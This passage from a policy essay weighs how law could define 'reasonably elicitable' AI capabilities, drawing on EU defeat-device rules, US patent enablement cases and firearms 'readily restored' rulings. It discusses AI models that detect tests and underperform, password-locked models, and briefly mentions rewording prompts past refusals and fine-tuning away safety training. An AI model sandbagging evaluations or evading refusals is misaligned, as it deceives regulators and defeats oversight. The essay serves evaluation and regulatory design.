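Even a diligent tester gets the wrong answer if the product behaves differently under test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted installing defeat devices in 11 million diesel vehicles. As the European Court of Auditors explain, the devices turned on the controls that reduce nitrogen oxide pollution when they detected a laboratory test, and turned them off outside the laboratory. An AI model that recognised a test and underperformed would mislead a regulator in a similar way.

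The EU already banned defeat devices, but its authorities did little to look for them. The EU's own research centre had reported in 2011 that cars emitted much more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. The European Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) found that most member states ran no additional tests to find out why. When several countries finally retested diesel cars, almost all recent models exceeded the limits on the road, some more than tenfold. Volkswagen's American settlements included a $1.45 billion civil penalty and a $2.8 billion criminal fine. By early 2019 no EU member state had penalised a manufacturer for breaking the vehicle-approval rules, although some had used consumer or commercial law. In the inequality above, both d and F had been close to zero in Europe.

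The EU responded by testing cars on public roads. In a real-driving emissions test, a car carries portable measuring equipment, and its average NOx emissions must stay below a limit both for the whole trip and for the urban part. The limit for diesel cars was initially 168 milligrams per kilometre, compared with 80 in the laboratory. It was later lowered to 114.4, and the remaining difference allowed for the lower accuracy of portable equipment.

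Carmakers must also declare the strategies their software uses to control emissions, and an undeclared strategy is itself a breach. Authorities must test cars already on the road, but the minimum numbers are small. The European Court of Auditors calculates that the Netherlands might have to check the emissions of only three cars a year. Recognised third parties may also run tests if they can afford the portable equipment, which costs around €80,000.

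Courts and regulators have since made the ban harder to evade. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that a device that improves emission control during approval tests is a defeat device even if the improvement also occurs occasionally in normal use, according to Sidley's *European Court of Justice Ruling on Defeat Devices in Diesel Vehicles* (2021). Under the "Euro 7" rules, which apply to new types of car from 29 November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (2025) tells inspectors to look for vehicles that detect test conditions and then change their emissions behaviour in an undocumented way. They should vary their tests and compare the results with special screening thresholds rather than the ordinary emission limits.

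AI regulators could apply that last idea by giving a model the same tasks in an obvious test and in a disguised one. They could treat a large gap between the scores as grounds for further investigation, even if both scores were below the legal threshold.

On-road testing is harder to copy for AI models. Ordinary driving produces the pollution that the law limits, so a road test can measure it. Ordinary conversations with an AI model rarely involve designing a pathogen, so a regulator could monitor millions of them without learning whether the model can design one. The nearest equivalent is a simulated attack, which the model might also recognise as a test. The road test also leaves out aggressive driving and temperatures below −7°C. That may be tolerable when the aim is to reduce total pollution, but a rule about dangerous capabilities mainly concerns unusual users.

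A duty to declare hidden strategies would also help less with AI than with cars. Volkswagen could have disclosed the function in its software, but a model might learn during training to underperform in tests without anyone intending it, and its developer would then have nothing to declare. Fine-tuning, which worked on most of the password-locked tasks, gives AI evaluators a partial substitute for disclosure.

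Vehicle approval also applies to the car as its maker sells it. An owner who removes a diesel particulate filter can increase particle emissions by a factor of 20 to 50, and the EU leaves such tampering to national law. A capability rule limited to the model as sold would exclude every capability that users could add or uncover by fine-tuning.

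## Reasonably elicitable capability and patent law's skilled person

Under the reasonably elicitable standard, a capability counts if the reference actor could add or uncover it by fine-tuning the model. The law therefore has to describe that actor in enough detail for developers to know whose efforts they must anticipate.

### Describing the reference actor

The description needs to cover at least skill, team size, money, time, access to the model, and knowledge of methods, any one of which can decide a case. Suppose the reference actor is a team of three experienced software engineers with $100,000, three months, permission to fine-tune, and every method published by the day of release. This team gets the same results as the $100,000 actor in the earlier examples, so only Model A crosses the 50% threshold. The table changes one part of the description at a time. The scores for skill, team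 size, time and access are new assumptions about the two invented models. The scores for money assume that each model gains a fixed number of points each time the budget doubles.

| Change to the reference actor | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 55%, yes | 40%, no |
| Undergraduates instead of engineers | 44%, no | 34%, no |
| One engineer instead of three | 48%, no | 36%, no |
| Two weeks instead of three months | 46%, no | 35%, no |
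| No permission to fine-tune | 41%, no | 33%, no |
| $400,000 instead of $100,000 | 64%, yes | 51%, yes |
| Knowledge of the method published 14 months later | At least 55%, yes | 60%, yes |

On the same assumption, Model A reaches the threshold at about $46,000 and Model B at about $370,000. At any budget between those figures, only Model A reaches the threshold, even though the developers reported identical scores for the two models.

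A budget also means little unless the law specifies what it can be spent on. At $150,000 a year each, three engineers cost about $112,000 for three months, so if wages count, the team exceeds the budget before paying for any computing. The company policy that Zhang found has the opposite problem, since it pairs a talented undergraduate with $1 million of computing. Spent well, $1 million would take Model B to about 58%, but an undergraduate who can buy only computing may not know which scaffold to build. A drafter could avoid both problems by setting separate figures for labour and computing.

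Access also needs to be defined carefully, because someone using a model through the developer's website can lose the account after a few suspicious requests, while someone with the parameters can try indefinitely. Knowledge could include only published papers, or also methods shared in private forums, which a developer would have trouble finding.

### Undue experimentation

Patent law has long used an imaginary person to decide how much effort is reasonable. An inventor receives a temporary monopoly in return for teaching the public how to make and use the invention. The first US patent statute, in 1790, required the description to enable "a workman or other person skilled in the art" to do so. Courts later added a requirement, not stated in the statute, that this person must not need "undue experimentation". This test closely resembles one for reasonable elicitability, since both depend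 on whether a specified person could reach a specified result with a tolerable amount of work.

The leading case on what "undue" means is *In re Jack R. Wands* (1988), decided by the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court that hears patent cases. Wands and his colleagues claimed a test for hepatitis B that used a type of antibody that binds very tightly to a protein on the virus. To make such antibodies, a laboratory fuses mouse immune cells with tumour cells and screens the resulting cell lines. The patent office accepted that these methods were well known but doubted that they worked reliably. The inventors had produced 143 promising cell lines, analysed nine of them further and found four that met the claim. The patent office calculated a success rate of 2.8% by dividing four by 143, while the inventors calculated 44% by dividing four by nine.

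The court ruled for the inventors. It refused to count untested cell lines as failures, because a method would then look less reliable the more untested lines an inventor stored. It also held that an "experiment" in this field was the whole procedure, from immunising the mice to finding an antibody, rather than the screening of one cell line. The inventors had carried out that procedure three times and succeeded each time. The court added that even a 2.8% success rate would not have decided the case, because no single numerical cutoff determines whether experimentation is undue.

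Elicitation raises the same question of whether to count each attempt or the whole series. Under the reasoning in *Wands*, a hundred attempts at a hacking task would count as one experiment if people in that field routinely make that many. But the inventors in *Wands* had a commercial test kit that showed which antibodies bound to the protein, and nobody sells a comparable kit for sorting through recipes for a pathogen.

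The ruling on untested cell lines would also stop Model A's developer from citing scaffolds it never tried as evidence that the model can't do better, though those scaffolds aren't evidence that it can, either. Judge Newman, dissenting in part, thought the inventors had tested too few lines to support such a broad claim, and the patent office had objected that nobody had shown the nine tested lines to be a random sample. If only four of the 143 lines had been good, a random sample of nine would have included all four about once in 130,000 tries. Finding four good lines among the nine is therefore strong evidence that more of the 143 were good if the sample was random, but much weaker evidence if the inventors chose the lines that looked best. An AI regulator that tests a sample of tasks or methods should therefore choose the sample itself.

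*Wands* lists eight factors for courts to weigh. Each has a counterpart in elicitation:

| Factor in *Wands* | Question about elicitation |
|---|---|
| Quantity of experimentation | How many attempts, how much computing and how much labour would it take to reach the threshold? |
| Direction or guidance | Do published instructions, including the developer's own, tell the actor what to try? |
| Working examples | Has anyone brought out the capability in this model or a similar one? |
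| Nature of the invention | What kind of task is it, and can the actor recognise a success? |
| State of the prior art | Which methods were known on the reference date? |
| Relative skill of those in the art | What can the reference actor do without instructions? |
| Predictability of the art | Does a method that works on one model usually work on others? |
| Breadth of the claims | Does the rule cover one narrow ability or a whole class? |

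Once the new method for Model B is published, the actor has guidance and a working example, and the cost of crossing the threshold falls from about $370,000 to $10,000 or less.

Skill is the factor that transfers least well. A patent court can hear evidence about what hepatitis researchers knew in 1980, because they belong to a profession with a typical level of training. People who misuse AI models have no shared profession or typical training, so a legislature has to choose the skill level itself.

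Weighing eight factors also gives developers poor notice. "Reasonable effort in view of eight considerations" is vaguer than the seat-belt standard that gave Chrysler too little notice. The law should therefore specify the actor's resources in numbers and use the *Wands* factors only to decide whether an actor with those resources would have succeeded.

Patent applicants and AI developers also have opposite incentives. Wands wanted to prove that his method worked, and he disclosed even his four failed cell fusions. Model A's developer knows the most about the technology but wants to prove that elicitation fails, so it has little reason to look for a method that works.

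### Trial and error in *Amgen v. Sanofi*

Under *Wands*, routine screening is reasonable. In *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court decided when screening becomes research that the inventor should have done. Amgen and Sanofi each sold an antibody that lowers cholesterol by blocking the protein PCSK9. Amgen then obtained two further patents covering every antibody that binds to certain parts of PCSK9 and blocks it. Amgen listed the amino acid sequences of 26 such antibodies and described two ways to find others. Sanofi argued that the class might contain millions.

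In Amgen's first method, the "roadmap", scientists would create a wide range of candidates and screen each one, according to the opinion as quoted by BioWorld. The second, "conservative substitution", started with an antibody known to work. RPX explains that scientists would replace some of its amino acids with others with similar properties, then test whether the altered antibody still worked. The Court unanimously held the claims invalid and described the methods as little more than "two research assignments". Ropes & Gray (2023) quote the Court's remark that leaving scientists to find out what works by painstaking experimentation is closer to "a hunting license" than to enablement.

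According to a client alert on JD Supra, the Court said that enablement does not depend on the total time needed to make every version of an invention. The alert's own explanation is that trial and error takes an unpredictable amount of effort and may produce nothing without some luck.

With Model B, the $100,000 team could reach 40% at release using known methods. It might have discovered the cheaper method 14 months early, but only by trying many ideas without knowing whether any would work. That would have been a research assignment, so the capability was not reasonably elicitable by that team. After someone published the method, the team only had to follow instructions. A drafter could therefore count work whose cost and outcome are roughly predictable, and exclude open-ended searches for new methods even when a lucky search would have been cheap.

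A legislature would also do harm by copying *Amgen*'s principle that the more an inventor claims, "the more one must enable", as quoted in Goodwin's *Supreme Court Affirms Amgen Patents’ Invalidity in Closely Watched Enablement Case* (2023). Amgen lost because it claimed a whole class of antibodies but had taught people to make only some of them. An attacker doesn't need the whole class. If Amgen's 26 antibodies had been toxins, their sequences would have been enough, even with millions of others undiscovered.

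Averaging scores over many tasks creates a similar risk. A model could score only 10% on a set of ten biological tasks because it reliably completes one and fails the rest. If that task is enough for an attack, a 50% threshold for the average is the wrong test. A legislature could instead set a separate threshold for each task that is dangerous on its own.

The Court did allow an inventor to claim a class based on a few examples if they share a general quality that makes the whole class suitable. It cited an old case in which Thomas Edison's rivals had made an electric lamp filament from carbonised paper but claimed every fibrous and textile material for that use. They lost because they had identified no quality common to all those materials that made them suitable as filaments.

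Regulators could use this idea to judge a model that nobody has tested thoroughly. If a scaffold raises scores on five models because it preserves their earlier reasoning, and Model A also loses its earlier reasoning between steps, the regulator has good grounds to expect an improvement. Those grounds are weaker if nobody understands why the scaffold helped the five models.

### Ordinary creativity, and the European test

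A reference actor who could only follow published recipes exactly would be unrealistically limited. The same problem arises in patent law's obviousness rule, which denies a patent for something that would have been obvious to a skilled person when the invention was made. In *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007), which concerned a patent on an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor, the US Supreme Court held that combining these two existing parts was obvious.

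The lower court assumed that a skilled person would consider only earlier devices designed to solve the same problem. The Supreme Court disagreed, because people often find uses for things beyond their original purpose and can fit several patents together "like pieces of a puzzle". The Court described the skilled person as someone of ordinary creativity, and KEI's *A person of ordinary skill not an automaton*, a collection of passages from the opinion, takes its title from that description.

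An AI developer should expect the reference actor to have this much creativity too. If one paper describes a scaffold for writing software and another describes a way for a model to improve its own instructions, a competent engineer would try them together on a hacking task. The developer could not defend its 30% result by pointing out that nobody had published that combination. In *KSR*, however, the Court said that trying known options is obvious where there is a finite number of identified, predictable solutions, whereas a prompt can take almost unlimited forms. The Court also warned against hindsight, which will tempt any tribunal that already knows which method worked on Model B.

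Under European law, a skilled person must be able to carry out the invention without "undue burden". In decision T 226/85, a Board of Appeal of the European Patent Office accepted a reasonable amount of trial and error, provided that the instructions or common knowledge led the skilled person from initial failures towards success. For random experiments, the board required an acceptable statistical chance of success. This statistical test suits elicitation better than the American list of factors in one respect, because a legislature could put a number on it. For example, it could treat a capability as reasonably elicitable if the reference actor would have at least a 10% chance of reaching the threshold within the budget.

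The European Patent Office accepts that the skilled person may be a team. Serious elicitation often needs a team, since the person who can build a scaffold may not be able to judge whether a biological answer is right.

### When a device is "capable of" a function

Patent courts have also had to decide whether a product has a capability that isn't in use. Some patents claim a device capable of performing a function, and a competitor can infringe them by selling such a device even if the function is switched off. National Law Review describes two lines of cases. In one, the function is already in the product and the user only has to unlock or select it. In the other, someone would first have to add or configure the function, and there is no infringement unless they do.

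The Federal Circuit's *Finjan v. Secure Computing* (2010) belongs to the first line. The defendants sold security products with eight software modules, each locked until the customer bought its key. Three of the modules could scan for previously unknown threats, using a technique Finjan had patented. The defendants argued that locked code can't be used. The court held that the products infringed Finjan's claims to systems and stored programs because the code was present at the time of sale, just as a car has an engine when the ignition is off. Finjan's claims to a method of scanning failed because they required someone to perform the steps in the United States, and the evidence showed only one test, in Germany.

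*Nazomi Communications, Inc. v. Nokia Corporation* (2014) went the other way. Two consumer products contained a chip with circuitry that could speed up programs written in Java, but only with extra software that the manufacturers had never licensed or installed. The Federal Circuit held that installing the software would add a new function rather than unlock an existing one. Similarly, in *Telemac Cellular Corporation v. Topp Telecom Inc* (2001), the patent covered a prepaid phone that could calculate charges for calls, including international ones. Topp's software blocked direct international calls. Telemac argued that the ability to bill for them was still in the source code, but the court held that a device does not infringe merely because someone could modify it to do so.

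Applied to AI models, these cases would make the result depend on the kind of work involved:

- **Rewording a request** to get past a refusal resembles using the key in *Finjan*, because the model itself stays the same.
- **Switching on a developer's own settings**, such as those that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, is also close to *Finjan*.
- **Building a scaffold** looks more like installing the missing software in *Nazomi*.
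- **Fine-tuning** changes the model's parameters, so a court following *Telemac* would probably call it a modification.

Model A would therefore lack the capability if its 55% depended on fine-tuning, but would have it if a clever prompt achieved the same score at the same cost. That distinction makes sense in patent law, where a seller should not be liable for what customers might turn the product into. But a law against misuse is aimed at those customers. Fine-tuning can also be very easy, as Greenblatt and colleagues found with some of their password-locked models.

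Executive Order 14110 took the opposite approach from patent law by covering models that "could be easily modified" to exhibit a dangerous ability. That test depends on how easy the modification is, which firearms law has tried to measure by the time and tools required. Even *Nazomi* leaves some room for this approach, because the court quoted an earlier statement that a manufacturer may be liable if it designed the device to be altered before operation. The court found no sign of such a design in the products before it, but a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service would have difficulty arguing that its model was not designed to be altered.

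The Federal Circuit made capability harder to prove in *INVT v. International Trade Commission* (2022). INVT's patent covered a phone that chooses settings for receiving data, sends its choice to a base station and then decodes data sent with those settings. Under the LTE mobile standard, a phone picks from 16 combinations, but the base station makes its own selection from a far larger set. INVT argued that phones were capable of decoding data sent with the settings they had chosen because they had to handle any settings the standard allowed.

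The court agreed that the claim concerned capability rather than actual use, but still ruled against INVT because nobody had shown that a base station ever selected the settings a phone had requested. The court held that proving capability generally requires showing that the product performs the function at least once in the environment the claim describes.

If an AI law adopted that rule of evidence, the reasonably elicitable standard would become much like the demonstrated one. Model A would legally have the capability, but a regulator could not act until it had spent the $100,000 and recorded 55%. INVT lacked the software that controls a base station, but some missing evidence about AI models would be far more hazardous to produce, since a complete demonstration might involve making a pathogen. Regulators should be able to rely on other evidence, such as results on similar models or scores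 that were still rising when testing stopped.

The court's point about the environment is more helpful. A phone's ability depended partly on equipment its maker did not sell. A hacking model's success also depends on its tools and on how well its targets are defended, so the law should specify both.

### An average practitioner or a well-equipped attacker

Patent law deliberately gives the skilled person average ability, because the public would learn little from a patent that only the world's best laboratory could follow. A threshold for misuse has a different purpose, since a single capable attacker may be enough to cause the harm.

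Suppose a thousand people want to misuse a model. Nine hundred have $10,000 each, 90 have $100,000 each and ten have $5 million each. The typical attacker, with $10,000, cannot get Model A or Model B over the threshold, but a hundred attackers could do it with Model A and ten with Model B. The mean budget is $68,000, which is enough for Model A but not for Model B. A test based on the "average attacker" would therefore give different results for Model A depending on whether "average" means typical or mean, and either version would miss the ten people who can get Model B over the threshold.

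The standard should probably assume the best-equipped attacker who would still gain significantly from the model, since Google DeepMind's definition of a capability threshold already requires a significant increase over existing tools. The best-equipped attacker overall might be a hostile state with almost unlimited money, and a standard based on that attacker would cover nearly everything that the merely possible standard covers. A state's weapons laboratory may also gain nothing from Model B that its own scientists couldn't provide. The limit on how well equipped the assumed attacker can be would differ between fields, so an experienced virologist might be above it for biology and well below it for hacking.

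Attackers also operate under different conditions from lawful practitioners. They can't advertise for staff or ask the developer for technical support, and they may have to avoid detection. But they can use stolen accounts and computing power, so the prices a laboratory pays may overstate their costs. The EU's code of practice refers to misuse actors for this kind of reason. A legislature could borrow patent law's method of reasoning about a hypothetical person but choose a quite different person.

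Patent law's fixed date is harder to apply to AI models. In *Wands*, the court considered the skill and methods available when the inventors filed their application, because they had to have taught the public their invention by then. Later advances could not make up for a poor description. A model remains in use long after release, and an attacker will use the methods available at the time of the attack.

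### AI assistance and the level of skill

AI tools can supply some of the skill that the reference actor lacks. In 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office asked for public comments on how AI affects what a person of ordinary skill knows and can do. A 2025 hacking experiment by Wei and colleagues already provides some direct evidence for elicitation. They had a model do work that would otherwise need an experienced prompt writer, although someone still had to set up the software.

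Cheap AI labour also weakens the distinction between routine screening and a research assignment. AISI reported in 2026 that its longest hacking attempts cost about $10 each on average, so $100,000 would pay for about 10,000 of them. A search that would have taken a team of engineers years might finish overnight, as long as software can check the results. The search could still fail, which would count against it under *Amgen*, but the reference actor would lose little by trying. AI assistance removes less of the work in biology, where someone may have to test each candidate in a laboratory.

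A legislature could respond by raising the reference actor's skill from time to time, but it would have trouble deciding by how much. A simpler approach would be to keep the human skill level fixed and add AI tools to the actor's resources, such as any model on public sale on the reference date, at its market price. Evaluators could then use the same tools, and a developer could estimate the result before release.

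This makes capabilities hard to attribute. Suppose an actor puts Model A in a scaffold that sends the hardest steps to a stronger model, and the combination scores 80%. If the stronger model scores 78% alone, Model A has contributed almost nothing, and the capability should not be attributed to it. The evaluator should therefore also test the stronger model without Model A. If the stronger model only wrote Model A's instructions or training examples, and Model A then reached 55% without further help, the capability belongs to Model A.

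## Firearms law on weapons that can be readily converted

US firearms law takes into account what a buyer could turn a product into, which patent courts mostly disregard. Federal law requires owners to register machine guns. If it covered only guns that already fire automatically, a seller could disable one and leave the buyer to repair it. Section 5845(b) of title 26 of the US Code therefore defines a machine gun as a weapon that "shoots, is designed to shoot, or can be readily restored to shoot" automatically. Automatic fire means more than one shot for a single function of the trigger.

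The first of these three tests is close to the demonstrated standard, because an examiner can settle it by firing the gun. "Readily restored" is a version of the reasonably elicitable standard that does not specify the reference actor. "Designed to shoot" has no counterpart among the three AI standards. Since 1982 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) has applied it to weapons whose design features allow automatic fire after a simple modification. An AI equivalent might cover a model that its developer trained specifically for hacking, even if the model did badly in tests.

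None of the three tests is as broad as the "merely possible" standard. ATF once came close by treating any gun that had ever been a machine gun as one forever, but a federal appeals court rejected that rule in 1994.

The definition also covers parts designed solely to convert a weapon into a machine gun. A legislature could similarly regulate a dataset or scaffold made only to elicit a prohibited capability. It could then act against the most dangerous elicitation tools without first deciding which models have the capability.

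### How much work the courts have accepted

The leading early case is the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Larry Smith* (1973). Smith had sold a Thompson submachine gun that a former owner had registered as unserviceable. The only evidence on restoring it came from an ATF officer, who said the work would take about eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop. The trial court called the meaning of "readily" "a matter of judgment" and decided that a working day was short enough, and the appeals court agreed.

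Two cases in 2006 concerned rifles that MK Specialties had built from decommissioned military M14 machine guns. Neither rifle fired automatically when ATF seized it. Judge Moore (2006) wrote the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. One TRW, Model M14, 7.62 Caliber Rifle*, which concerned William Alverson's rifle. Alverson's own expert estimated that restoring it to the manufacturer's specifications would take four to six hours. The court assumed it would take six hours and still held that the rifle was a machine gun.

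The Ninth Circuit reached the same result six weeks later in *United States v. TRW Rifle 7.62x51mm Caliber*. ATF had converted an identical rifle in 45 minutes with common tools. Michael Kelly, who owned MK Specialties and was the rifle owner's expert, estimated that the work would take about two hours. The court accepted his figure and held that two hours with ordinary tools met the "readily" standard, even if the work needed a skilled person.

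The table compares these rulings with others that Moore or the dissenting judge discussed.

| Case | Time | Tools, skill and cost | Readily restored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Woodlan* (1976) | 2 minutes | Not stated | Yes |
| *Catanzaro* (1973) | 1 hour | $15 of easily obtained parts | Yes |
| *TRW Rifle* (2006) | About 2 hours | Ordinary tools, skilled worker | Yes |
| *One TRW* (2006) | Up to 6 hours | Expert with suitable machinery, no missing parts | Yes |
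| *Smith* (1973) | About 8 hours | Properly equipped machine shop | Yes |
| *Seven Miscellaneous Firearms* (1980) | 4 to more than 30 hours | Expert gunsmith, tools costing up to $65,000, essential parts unavailable in the US | No |

The conversion times overlap, so hours alone did not decide these cases. The 1980 case involved a museum collection, and converting the guns might have destroyed them or injured whoever fired them. Someone whose gun would take 15 hours and $5,000 to convert could not tell from these rulings whether it was a machine gun. Moore added that the successful cases do not mark the outer limit of "readily".

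She also held that the meaning of "readily" depends on the object. A car that someone could restore in ten hours for $500 would probably count as readily restored, but a skateboard that needed the same work would not. This is a poor rule for AI misuse, because spending $5 million on elicitation might seem minor for a model that cost $500 million to train, but very few attackers could afford it.

Judge Griffin, dissenting, thought it defied common sense to call four to six hours of an expert gunsmith's work quick and easy. He preferred a Florida court's definition, which assumes a reasonably skilled worker with commonly available tools and excludes the resources of a master machinist. He and Moore in effect chose different reference actors. The same choice decides whether Model A, which scores 55% with experienced engineers and 44% with undergraduates, counts as having the prohibited capability.

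An earlier Ninth Circuit ruling had considered the defendant's own expertise. Under that approach, whether a rifle counted as a machine gun could depend on who had it. According to the Department of Justice's brief in *Kelly v. United States*, Kelly later asked the Supreme Court whether judges could rely on what a person with technical expertise could do. A test based on the owner's skill would make little sense for an AI model with millions of users, because the developer is usually the owner and the attackers are other people.

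The evidence in the two rifle cases is also relevant to AI. ATF did not have to convert the Ninth Circuit owner's rifle, because it had converted an identical one. In Alverson's case, Moore set aside ATF's report and relied on the expert's estimate. The government had to show only probable cause, and Alverson then had to prove that his rifle was not a machine gun. That standard is much easier for a regulator to meet than the one in *INVT*, which generally required the patent holder to show the product performing the function at least once.

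However, results on one model are less reliable evidence about another. Two rifles of the same make share a mechanism, but Models A and B respond quite differently to further work despite having the same test score.

### Restoring an old ability or adding a new one

Both owners argued that their rifles could not be "restored" to automatic fire because the rifles had never fired automatically in their rebuilt form. The courts answered that the main parts came from machine guns. Moore also thought "restore" could cover a weapon that had never fired automatically. Griffin said that reading would leave the word without limits.

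The same dispute could arise over fine-tuning. An attacker who undoes the safety training that taught a model to refuse hacking requests has restored an ability, but "restored" is a strained description of teaching the model a skill it never had. Evaluators often cannot tell which has happened, so an AI law should avoid the word "restored".

Another federal statute, the Gun Control Act of 1968, covers a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile, even if the weapon was never able to fire one before. Applied to AI, that wording would cover both fine-tuning that restores a capability and fine-tuning that adds a new one. The main issue would then be how much work the fine-tuning takes.

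### The eight factors applied to Model A

Moore collected eight considerations from earlier decisions, and ATF adopted them as a regulation in 2022. According to Small Arms Review, ATF proposed the same definition of "readily" for 27 CFR 478.11 and 479.11. ATF's *§ 479.11 Meaning of terms* defines the word as describing a process that is "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", though not necessarily the quickest or easiest available, and then lists the considerations.

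The table applies them to Model A, using the team of three engineers with $100,000 and three months. The entries on ease, equipment and parts are new assumptions.

| Factor | Question about elicitation | Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How many hours of labour and computing does the work take? | Up to three months, as two weeks gives only 46% |
| Ease | How much adjustment and trial and error is necessary? | The methods are public, but the team must adapt them |
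| Expertise | What must the actor already know? | Experienced engineers succeed and undergraduates do not |
| Equipment | What computing and software does the actor need? | Rented processors and free software |
| Parts availability | Can the actor obtain the training data and other tools? | Yes, from public sources |
| Expense | What does it cost to reach the threshold? | About $46,000 |
| Scope | How much must the actor change the model? | Fine-tuning is necessary, as the score without it is 41% |
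| Feasibility | Would the work ruin the model? | Little risk, as the team can start again from the original |

Model A looks readily convertible on equipment, parts and feasibility, but not on time and expertise. Three months of full-time work by three engineers is about 1,560 hours, or 195 times the working day in *Smith*. A court that followed the firearms cases closely would probably decide that Model A cannot "readily" reach the threshold, even though the $100,000 team can bring out the capability. A legislature that copied the word "readily" might therefore adopt a much narrower standard than it intended.

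Some models would meet even the narrow version. Wei and colleagues improved an open-weight hacking model using computing equivalent to only eight hours on one processor. A person could do something else during that time, whereas the eight hours in *Smith* were a machinist's labour. An AI law should count labour and computing time separately.

The parts factor also produces a different result from patent law. In *Nazomi*, devices lacked a capability because nobody had installed the necessary software. In an unpublished 1993 decision, the Sixth Circuit held that a disassembled weapon could be readily restored despite a missing part, because the part could be bought. A model that needs a freely downloadable scaffold would not infringe under the patent rule but could still fall within the firearms rule.

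The factors for whether a gun can be readily converted measure the work needed to convert one gun, and a gunsmith would have to repeat that work on the next. An AI team can share its scaffold or fine-tuned parameters, and later users may then need only minutes to elicit the same capability. Regulators should therefore measure how much effort the next user needs once the scaffold or parameters are public.

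### Parts kits and *Bondi v. VanDerStok*

ATF's 2022 rule also applied "readily" to kits for building guns at home, and to unfinished frames and receivers, the main structural parts of a gun. Sellers of covered products had to get a licence, add serial numbers, keep records and run background checks. Makers and owners challenged the rule before it took full effect, arguing that the Gun Control Act did not cover such products.

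The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in March 2025. The "Buy Build Shoot" kit was important evidence. According to the ABA Journal, a first-time user had built a working gun from it in 21 minutes with common tools. The Federalist Society summarises Justice Gorsuch's reasoning in two steps. First, people ordinarily describe an incomplete object by its intended use, so a kit containing everything needed for a gun can be a "weapon". Second, the Act expressly covers starter guns, which also need work before they can fire a bullet, and the kit took no more effort to convert.

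The holding is limited because the challengers attacked the rule as a whole, and the government therefore needed to show only that the Act covered some of the products. Howe notes in *Supreme Court upholds regulation on "ghost guns"* that the Court left room for challenges over particular products. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, kits that require more expertise or special tools might fall outside the Act.

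Justice Thomas, dissenting, argued that the Act did not cover unfinished frames or parts kits at all. Justice Alito objected to the lenient test the majority applied to this kind of challenge.

An AI regulator could win a similar case without learning how far its rule reaches. It might defend the rule using the example of a model that crosses the threshold when a customer changes two recommended settings. A court could uphold the rule on that evidence without clarifying how it applies to Model A.

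The argument from intended use is also weaker for AI. A box of gun parts has one obvious purpose, but developers sell general-purpose models for writing, programming and many other tasks. It would be odd to call such a model an unfinished weapon just because an attacker could fine-tune it. The case for regulating it has to rest on how easily someone could misuse it and how much harm that would cause.

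### Known conversion routes and undiscovered ones

In the rifle cases, the experts on both sides knew how the conversion would work and disagreed mainly about how long it would take, with estimates for the same make of rifle ranging from 45 minutes to six hours. Evaluators of an AI model usually know less. They can inspect the model's parameters but cannot tell from them what it could do after further training, and they may not know whether any method would bring it to the threshold.

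The eight factors therefore work best once someone has found a method. At release, an evaluator could estimate the effort needed to apply known techniques to Model B, but not the effort needed for an easier method published later. Counting only the later user's effort would ignore the work of finding that method, but including that work would bring back patent law's problem of undue experimentation.

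Firearms law faced a similar problem when small devices that convert certain semi-automatic pistols to automatic fire became widely available, long after many of the pistols went on sale. The pistols became easier to convert even though they had not changed. California responded in 2025 with AB 1127, which bars licensed dealers from selling certain pistols that a person can readily convert by hand or with common household tools. AmmoLand's *ATF Moves to Cut Fingerprint, Photo Requirements for NFA Gun Owners* (2026) reports that the federal Justice Department is suing California over the law, which opponents call a "Glock ban".

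The phrase "household tools" gives a seller more guidance than "readily" alone, and it implies a much less capable actor than someone with a machine shop. An AI law could similarly limit the reference actor to an ordinary computer and publicly available software. Model A would fall outside such a rule if fine-tuning it required a rack of specialised processors. But anyone with a credit card can rent those processors, so the law would have to specify whether rented equipment counts. It would also need regular revision, because household computers improve much faster than household tools.

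A pistol maker that knows how a conversion device works can redesign the part the device depends on. An AI developer can likewise block a known prompt or withdraw a fine-tuning service, but it has no comparable way to design against methods nobody has discovered.

### Whether "readily" is too vague

Under the US Constitution, a law is void for vagueness if it fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it prohibits or is so loose that it invites arbitrary enforcement. Gun owners have challenged the word "readily" on this ground since at least 1973, mostly without success.

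The Justice Department collected the rulings in the Federal Register (2022) when it issued ATF's rule. In one case, New York gun owners argued that whether someone could readily convert a magazine depended on that person's knowledge, skill and tools. The Second Circuit replied in 2015 that similar words had been in federal law since 1994 and that nothing in the record showed they had caused confusion. In its M14 case, the Ninth Circuit found "readily restored" unambiguous and refused to apply the rule of lenity, which resolves serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

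Other rulings support the objection. *Frame and Receiver Ruling May Have Ramifications Beyond 'Ghost Guns'* (Knighton, 2026) quotes the gun-rights lawyer Stephen Halbrook on a 1998 case he litigated against Columbus, Ohio. The Sixth Circuit held that the phrase "may be readily assembled" did not tell a person of average intelligence which combinations of parts the city had banned. But federal courts upheld nearly the same phrase in a New Jersey law.

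The objection succeeded again in August 2026, when Judge Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held that key definitions in ATF's 2022 rule were unconstitutionally vague (TechSpot, *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally*, 2026). He found that the eight factors did not establish when a piece of metal or plastic became a firearm, and that they gave ATF too much discretion. He also held that the restrictions violated the Second Amendment. *VanDerStok* had not settled either point, because it concerned only ATF's authority under the Act.

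O'Connor's injunction bars ATF from enforcing the rule only against the company Defense Distributed and current and future members of the Second Amendment Foundation. Halbrook expects a wider effect if the Fifth Circuit upholds the decision. The older machine-gun wording remains in the statute, and ATF kept "can be readily restored" when it revised its own definition in May 2026, according to AmmoLand's *ATF Revised Machine Gun Definition Does Not Go Far Enough* (2026).

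An AI law that states the reference actor's resources in numbers would avoid much of this trouble, but precise limits encourage evasion. If the limit for converting a weapon were eight hours, a seller could design a kit that took nine. An AI developer would find that harder, because it can't adjust the resources needed to elicit a capability so exactly, or even measure them with confidence. Numerical limits may therefore suit AI models better than guns.

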